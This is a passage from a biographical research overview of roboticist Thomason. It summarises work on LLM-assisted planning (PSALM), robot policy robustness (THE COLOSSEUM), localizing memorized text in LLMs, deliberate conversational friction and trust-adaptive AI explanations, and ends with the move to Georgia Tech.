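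3. The LLM reads this report and predicts the preconditions and effects of each action. A simple hand-written program also extracts whatever the report states outright.
4. The system updates its confidence in each possible rule and draws a set of rules according to those confidences. The planner uses them to look for a complete plan, which the simulator then tries.

A rule gets a confidence of 1 when it first appears. After that, each round updates it to

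0.8 × old confidence + 0.2 × (1 if the LLM predicts the rule again, 0 if it doesn't).

If the LLM makes a bad guess only once, confidence in the guess falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, and it reaches the planner less and less often. Confidence in rules taken directly from the simulator's report never falls.

The team tested PSALM in seven domains from planning competitions, including mixing cocktails, painting floor tiles and changing tyres. It learned from one task in each domain and then attempted 20. PSALM recovered every rule in all seven domains, and the planner solved every task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the LLMs that wrote plans directly, averaged 36.4%, with 100% on changing tyres and 0% on cocktails. It was released in 2024, so the size of the gap doesn't indicate how current models would do.

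When asked to write the rules without any trial and error, GPT-4 Turbo, the LLM used in PSALM, got between 41% and 70% of them right, depending on the domain. With those rules, the planner solved 5% of the tasks in one domain and none in the other six. A planner with partly correct rules may find no plan, or one that fails when the robot tries it.

The feedback mattered more than the LLM for getting the rules right. A version that chose actions at random instead of asking the LLM also recovered every rule, but needed many more steps. Without the error messages, PSALM failed to learn the correct rules in a block-building domain and needed seven times as many steps in a very simple one. This is a serious limitation for real robots, because a robot that fails to open a jar gets no message saying which precondition is missing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a human operator could describe the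 failure. Somebody would also have to supply the vocabulary for describing objects, or derive it from the robot's surroundings. *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to environments that the system observes through images.

### How robot policies cope with changed conditions

*ProgPrompt* and PSALM both assume that the robot can carry out a step such as "grab the salmon". Real robots often do this with a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next movement from what the robot senses. Researchers usually test a policy in a setting much like the one they trained it in, which reveals little about how well it would work in a different kitchen.

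*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring this. It has 20 simulated tasks for a robot arm, from opening a drawer to emptying a dishwasher, and 14 kinds of change to the scene. The changes include the colour, texture, size, friction and mass of objects, the lighting, the camera's position, and extra objects on the table. Policies learn each task from 100 demonstrations without any of these changes. The benchmark then tests them with one change at a time, and with all of them together.

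Single changes reduced the success rates of the five systems tested by 30–50%, and all the changes together reduced them by more than 75%. Extra objects, a different colour for the target object and different lighting lowered success the most, while changes in size had less effect. For one policy, PerAct, average success fell from 34.5% to 6.4% when all the changes were made at once. Training PerAct on scenes with all the changes recovered about 21 of those 28 percentage points, so the drop was partly due to too little variety in the training data.

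The policy's design also mattered. PerAct and another policy, which both convert camera images into a three-dimensional scene before acting, generally did better than two that work from flat images, and performed well when the camera moved. Clutter barely affected one of the flat-image policies, possibly because its vision component had learned from cluttered real-world photographs. VoxPoser, which uses an LLM to write code that guides the arm and had no training on these tasks, kept its performance under almost every change, but only on the two tasks it was already good at.

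A benchmark like this is useful only if failures in simulation predict failures on real robots. To test this, the team 3D-printed the objects for four of the tasks and trained PerAct on a physical arm. Results in the two settings were fairly well correlated (R² = 0.614, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Changing the colour of the object the arm had to handle cut success on the real robot by 82.6%. A robot meant to understand "pick up the mug" in any kitchen would have to do better, since mugs come in many colours. The test was small, though, with five demonstrations per task and two alternatives for each change.

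In 2025 Thomason won a DARPA grant to work on assuring the behaviour of pretrained robot policies, which learn from a large amount of data before anyone adapts them to a particular job. According to its title, the project aims to do this by combining statistical machine learning with software testing methods. Thomason leads it with Souti Chattopadhyay and William Halfond, under a DARPA programme on safe robots for open environments. The grant, for July 2025 to June 2026, is worth $197,457, of which Thomason's share is $108,223. *THE COLOSSEUM* can show that a policy often fails when the light changes, but an assurance method would also have to give an operator grounds for trusting a policy before using it somewhere new.

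### Thomason's views on the safe use of language models

In *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies*, a March 2024 Scientific American article, Thomason said it isn't "generally safe" to put LLMs into products that clients use, whether or not a robot is involved. The article also reports that, in one project, Thomason had shut down a suggestion to put LLMs into assistive technology for elderly people. Thomason wanted to use LLMs for what they do well, which is "sounding like someone who knows what he's talking about."

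Thomason argued for limiting what LLMs control but saw a clear use for them in robotics. An LLM has been trained on so many recipes that nobody needs to tell it that making a potato hash involves steps such as finding a potato and finding a knife. Thomason proposed letting the LLM suggest a plan and having a planning program written by an expert decide what the robot does. As an example, Thomason imagined an LLM recommending that the robot boil potatoes by putting raw chicken in a pot and dancing around it. The expert's program would require a clean pot filled with water and would have no action for dancing.

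The proposal works well against nonsensical actions, because a planner can't produce an action that its rules don't contain. It does less about harmful requests that a robot can carry out. The *Scientific American* article describes an experiment by Andrew Hundt and colleagues in which a simulated robot had to "pack the criminal in the brown box", choosing from blocks with people's faces on them. It picked Black and brown faces about 9% more often than white ones. Putting a block in a box is a valid action, so a planner would have allowed it unless an expert had thought to forbid that kind of choice. Anirudha Majumdar, a roboticist at Princeton, gave *Communications of the ACM* the example of a person asking a robot for a knife. The person might be a child, and a rule requiring only that the robot be holding the knife would not prevent the handover.

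This proposal is also in some tension with PSALM, which the lab released three months later. Thomason's safety argument depends on an expert having written the rules, and PSALM is meant to spare the expert most of that work. Its rules are still more trustworthy than an LLM's unchecked guesses, because the simulator has tested them. But they describe what makes an action possible, not what makes it safe. PSALM also learns from failed actions, which are harmless in a simulated bar but could be dangerous near a real stove. An expert could still add safety rules to the ones PSALM learns, which would keep some of the protection Thomason described.

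Other roboticists worry less about putting LLMs in robots. Stefanie Tellex, who had sat on Thomason's thesis committee, told *Scientific American* that it is "probably one of the safest things you can do" with an LLM, compared with generating phishing emails or fake news. Another reason not to worry yet, according to the article, is that robots still struggle with simple physical tasks such as opening drawers. That argument gets weaker as robots improve, and it doesn't apply to harm a robot can do just by talking, such as giving a confused person bad advice.

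That matters in elder care, the subject of a study Thomason co-authored a year after the interview. *Promoting Cognitive Health in Elder Care* (Lima, O'Connell et al., 2025) is about socially assistive robots powered by LLMs. Such robots help people mainly through conversation and encouragement rather than physical work. Matarić, a pioneer of the field, was the senior author. *Scientific American* did not name the project in which Thomason had rejected LLMs, and nothing connects it to this one, so the study is not clear evidence of a change of mind. Thomason's general warning was also about products, whereas a research study can limit what a robot talks about and have staff step in when something goes wrong. Whether a study meets Thomason's standard depends on safeguards like these, not on whether it uses an LLM.

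## Research on language models and their users, and the move to Georgia Tech, 2023–2026

### Finding memorized text

A language model can do harm without controlling a robot, for example by repeating private information from its training text. In 2021 researchers got GPT-2 to reproduce people's contact details word for word. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and California has a similar law. But a trained network doesn't keep that data in a separate record that can be deleted, and retraining it without the text takes a lot of computation. Finding the neurons that produce the text, which researchers call localization, and switching them off would take less.

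Several groups had proposed localization methods by 2023. They usually judged a method by whether editing the weights it found changed the model's output, which is a poor test because editing the wrong weights can also change the output. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) designed two more direct tests, INJ and DEL, in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, which was published at the NAACL conference in June 2024.

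Both tests look for neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggested that LLMs store knowledge. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ h_i × v_i

Here h_i is how strongly neuron i responds to the current text, and v_i is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes when it responds. Switching a neuron off means setting h_i to zero.

INJ tests localization methods on cases where the right answer is known. The team took 156 sentences that the models had not seen in training, each defining something that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the v_i lists and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. The localization method then had to find the neurons whose lists they had trained.

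The team compared five methods:

- Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the passage.
- Activations scores a neuron by the size of its contribution, which is |h_i| times the length of v_i, averaged over the passage.
- Integrated gradients raises the activations from zero to their normal values and adds up how much the prediction depends on each one along the way.
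- Slimming learns a multiplier for every neuron at once. It tries to keep the passage predictable while making the multipliers as small as possible in total.
- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes each multiplier towards 0 or 1, since in the end a neuron is either off or on.

The last two come from network pruning, which makes models smaller by removing neurons they can do without.

DEL uses passages that models had already memorized. The team collected 505 for each of two Pythia models, whose training data is public, and 105 for GPT2-XL. The passages included poems, the signs of the zodiac, the MIT License and a journalist's email address. To test a method, the team switched off the neurons it had picked for one passage, then measured how many of that passage's tokens (words or pieces of words) the model still predicted correctly and how well it still remembered the other passages.

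The table gives results for the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, when each method picked 0.5% of the neurons in a layer. In INJ, the team had trained 0.1% of them.

| Method | Trained neurons found (INJ) | Accuracy lost on the target passage (DEL) | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages (DEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
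| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

All the methods tested on this model did far better than chance. The study gives no results on it for Zero-Out, which is slow. The pruning methods ranked highest in both tests, probably because they consider many neurons together. Chang and colleagues report that the two tests rank the methods in the same order, but the lower ranks are less consistent. On this model, Activations found more of the trained neurons than integrated gradients did, but switching off the neurons it chose erased less of the target passage.

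None of the methods could remove one passage without damaging others. When the share of neurons selected by Hard Concrete rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the loss on the target passage doubled, but the loss on other passages nearly quadrupled. In GPT2-XL, removing one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with each other.

The methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous quotations from different books, so a model could well have learned those quotations together. The overlap might not matter to a company that wants to remove every address, but it would matter to one that has to remove a single copyrighted poem.

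Later work partly supports the idea of shared neurons. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that memorization often relies on a model's general abilities, so nobody can remove it afterwards without some damage. It instead proposes confining memorized text to particular neurons during training, which requires labels showing which documents are duplicates.

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited neurons' output vectors, v_i, instead of switching the neurons off. In principle, this preserves a neuron's other functions. They made at most five edits for each of 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce. Afterwards, at least one of 21 attempts still recovered the text in 24.45% of cases, compared with 32.02% for the closest earlier method.

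They also found that a common test for memorization exaggerates it. The test gives the model the correct text before each token, so one mistake doesn't affect the rest. Of 6,831 passages that seemed memorized on this test, the model could reproduce only 634 by itself. DEL scores forgetting in the same way, so a model that still gets 40% of the tokens right in DEL may be unable to reproduce the passage at all.

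Chang and colleagues had left out attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in a text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, choosing ones the model didn't need to predict Wikipedia text. The number of passages it could reproduce from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, and its predictions on the Wikipedia text improved slightly. Using a different benchmark to choose heads gave a different set, but removing those also reduced memorization, which suggests that memorization is spread widely across the heads. Removing heads could make a model less likely to leak text in general, but it can't be used to delete one person's address. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also warn that other prompts might still extract the text.

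It may be easier to stop a model from memorizing text in the first place. In *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), Jia's group at USC trained models on text with biographies, book passages and test questions inserted up to 256 times. They found that memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the training set, and that models can forget sensitive text if it stops appearing in training. They recommend using more training data and putting sensitive text early in training.

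The advice about timing may not work for everything. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that later training keeps overwriting passages that the Pythia models memorized through many repetitions. Passages that the models memorized after five or fewer appearances were mostly not overwritten. A private person's address is more likely to be in the second group.

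### Deliberate friction in conversation

Thomason's other research on LLMs was about the people who use them. Designers of dialogue systems usually try to keep conversations short, and some training methods penalise every extra turn. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues argue in *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) that this encourages people to accept answers without thinking about them. Their co-authors included Thomason, Srinivasan, Malihe Alikhani at Northeastern University, and Dilek Hakkani-Tür, who had worked on TEACh. DARPA funded the work through a programme on friction and accountability in conversation.

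They define positive friction as a deliberate move that slows an interaction down for the sake of a better result later, even if the user finds it intrusive. The off-topic questions of Thomason's Austin robot would qualify. The paper lists five kinds:

- revealing an assumption ("I assume you mean the center of town")
- pausing ("Let me think")
- restating something for emphasis
- giving more detail than the user asked for
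- probing with a question ("Which drawer should I open?")

Deciding what counts as friction was difficult. The team gave ten engineering undergraduates a short lecture on it and had them label conversations, but agreement between pairs of students reached at most 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The main experiment added three of the five kinds to LLM assistants by describing each kind in the prompt, with examples. One assistant made travel and restaurant bookings. The other did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based counterpart of ALFRED. A second LLM, GPT-4o-mini, played the user.

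| Friction added | Bookings completed | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Revealing assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Probing | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Giving extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

Repeating all of a user's requirements back when booking helped more than asking questions did. In the household tasks, only probing made a clear difference, and using all three kinds made things worse. İnan and colleagues suspect that talking used up steps the agent needed for acting.

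These results are weaker support for slowing down than the title suggests. The booking conversations had no more turns with friction than without it (4.5 to 4.8 on average, against 4.8), so the gain came from what the assistant said. In the household tasks, the version without friction couldn't talk to the user at all, so it is unsurprising that probing helped by getting the agent information it otherwise couldn't ask for. Simulated users also don't get impatient, while İnan and colleagues acknowledge that too much friction would frustrate people and suggest adjusting the amount to each user.

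### Adjusting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a version of that suggestion on people in *Adjust for Trust*, which they presented at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference in Cyprus in March 2026. The study's goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options each, and in the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

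In most of the experiments, the "AI" was a simple program that picked a confidence level between 50% and 95% at random and then gave the right answer with that probability. It was right 71% of the time. An overconfident version, used in some of the science sessions, was right 64% of the time. Without help, participants got 67% of the science questions right and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right. Because the program was no more accurate than the doctors, they could benefit from it only by telling its good advice from its bad.

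Srinivasan and Thomason studied cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of correct ones they rejected. Both depended on trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

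From then on, if the last trust rating was below 5, the assistant added a few sentences supporting its answer. If the rating was above 8, it added a reason why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written both kinds of explanation in advance. The science groups had 30 people per condition and the doctors' groups had 20.

When trust was low, supporting explanations cut under-reliance by 13–31% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%, depending on the task and the version of the AI. When trust was high, counter-explanations cut over-reliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Srinivasan and Thomason tried combining the two in two settings, and in both the combination worked better than either alone.

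Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. This fits Thomason's 2024 remark that LLMs are good at sounding knowledgeable, since a fluent argument can also persuade people of a wrong diagnosis.

Some of the benefit may have come from having more time to think, because participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate experiment on the science questions, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason instead showed a false message, "The AI is thinking...", for ten seconds before the advice appeared, but it made little difference.

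They also ran the science task with a real LLM, the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B. It answered each question ten times, and the majority answer became its advice. It showed the reasoning behind one of the majority answers when the user's trust was low, and behind a dissenting answer, if there was one, when trust was high. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Accuracy at those moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

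The main obstacle to using this in practice is that an assistant doesn't normally know how much someone trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from the record of the session. One keeps a running score between −1 and 1:

new score = r × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − r) × old score

A larger r gives more weight to recent answers. With r = 0.2, for example, a right answer followed by a wrong one takes the score from 0 to 0.2 and then to −0.04. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.43 with the trust people reported. The best method, a model trained on 45 earlier sessions, reached 0.51. No method got an F1 score above 0.5 for spotting moments of high or low trust, so an assistant that relied on these estimates would often intervene at the wrong time.

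Participants also learned the right answer after every problem. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out, so trust probably develops differently in a clinic. High trust isn't always a mistake, and if an assistant is much more accurate than its user, giving the user reasons to doubt it could make decisions worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing a person's trust with the assistant's actual reliability, which would be a better rule than a fixed threshold.

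The researchers had trouble finding enough doctors on Prolific, the website where they recruited participants, so they didn't test the overconfident program or the real LLM on diagnosis, the task where mistakes would matter most.

### The move to Georgia Tech

In Georgia Tech's announcement of 4 September 2026, *New Associate Professor Sees Research Becoming More Human-Centered*, Thomason called the human-computer interaction research at the School of Interactive Computing "a big factor" in the decision to move. Thomason wants to learn from colleagues there how to run good studies with human subjects, involve people in the design of a system, and identify its actual users and ask them what would help. The GLAMOR lab is also moving to Georgia Tech.

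In the announcement, Thomason also said that research on language and robots had become "more crowded and accessible" after companies released commercial LLMs in 2022, since roboticists could add language to their systems without building it themselves. Robot hardware had also become cheaper and more standardised. *ProgPrompt*, which needed little more than a well-designed prompt, was an early example of how much easier the work had become. Now that everybody had a chatbot on their phone, Thomason had become more interested in making conversations with chatbots smoother and more useful.

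The lab still works on robots. Thomason's profile at Georgia Tech lists three lines of research, none of them specifically about trust or reliance. The first trains models on language, perception and physical action together, and the texture project with Heather Culbertson is close to it. The second uses a speaker's surroundings to help a system reason about images or follow instructions. The third covers recognising speech and sign language, and applications in accessibility and health.
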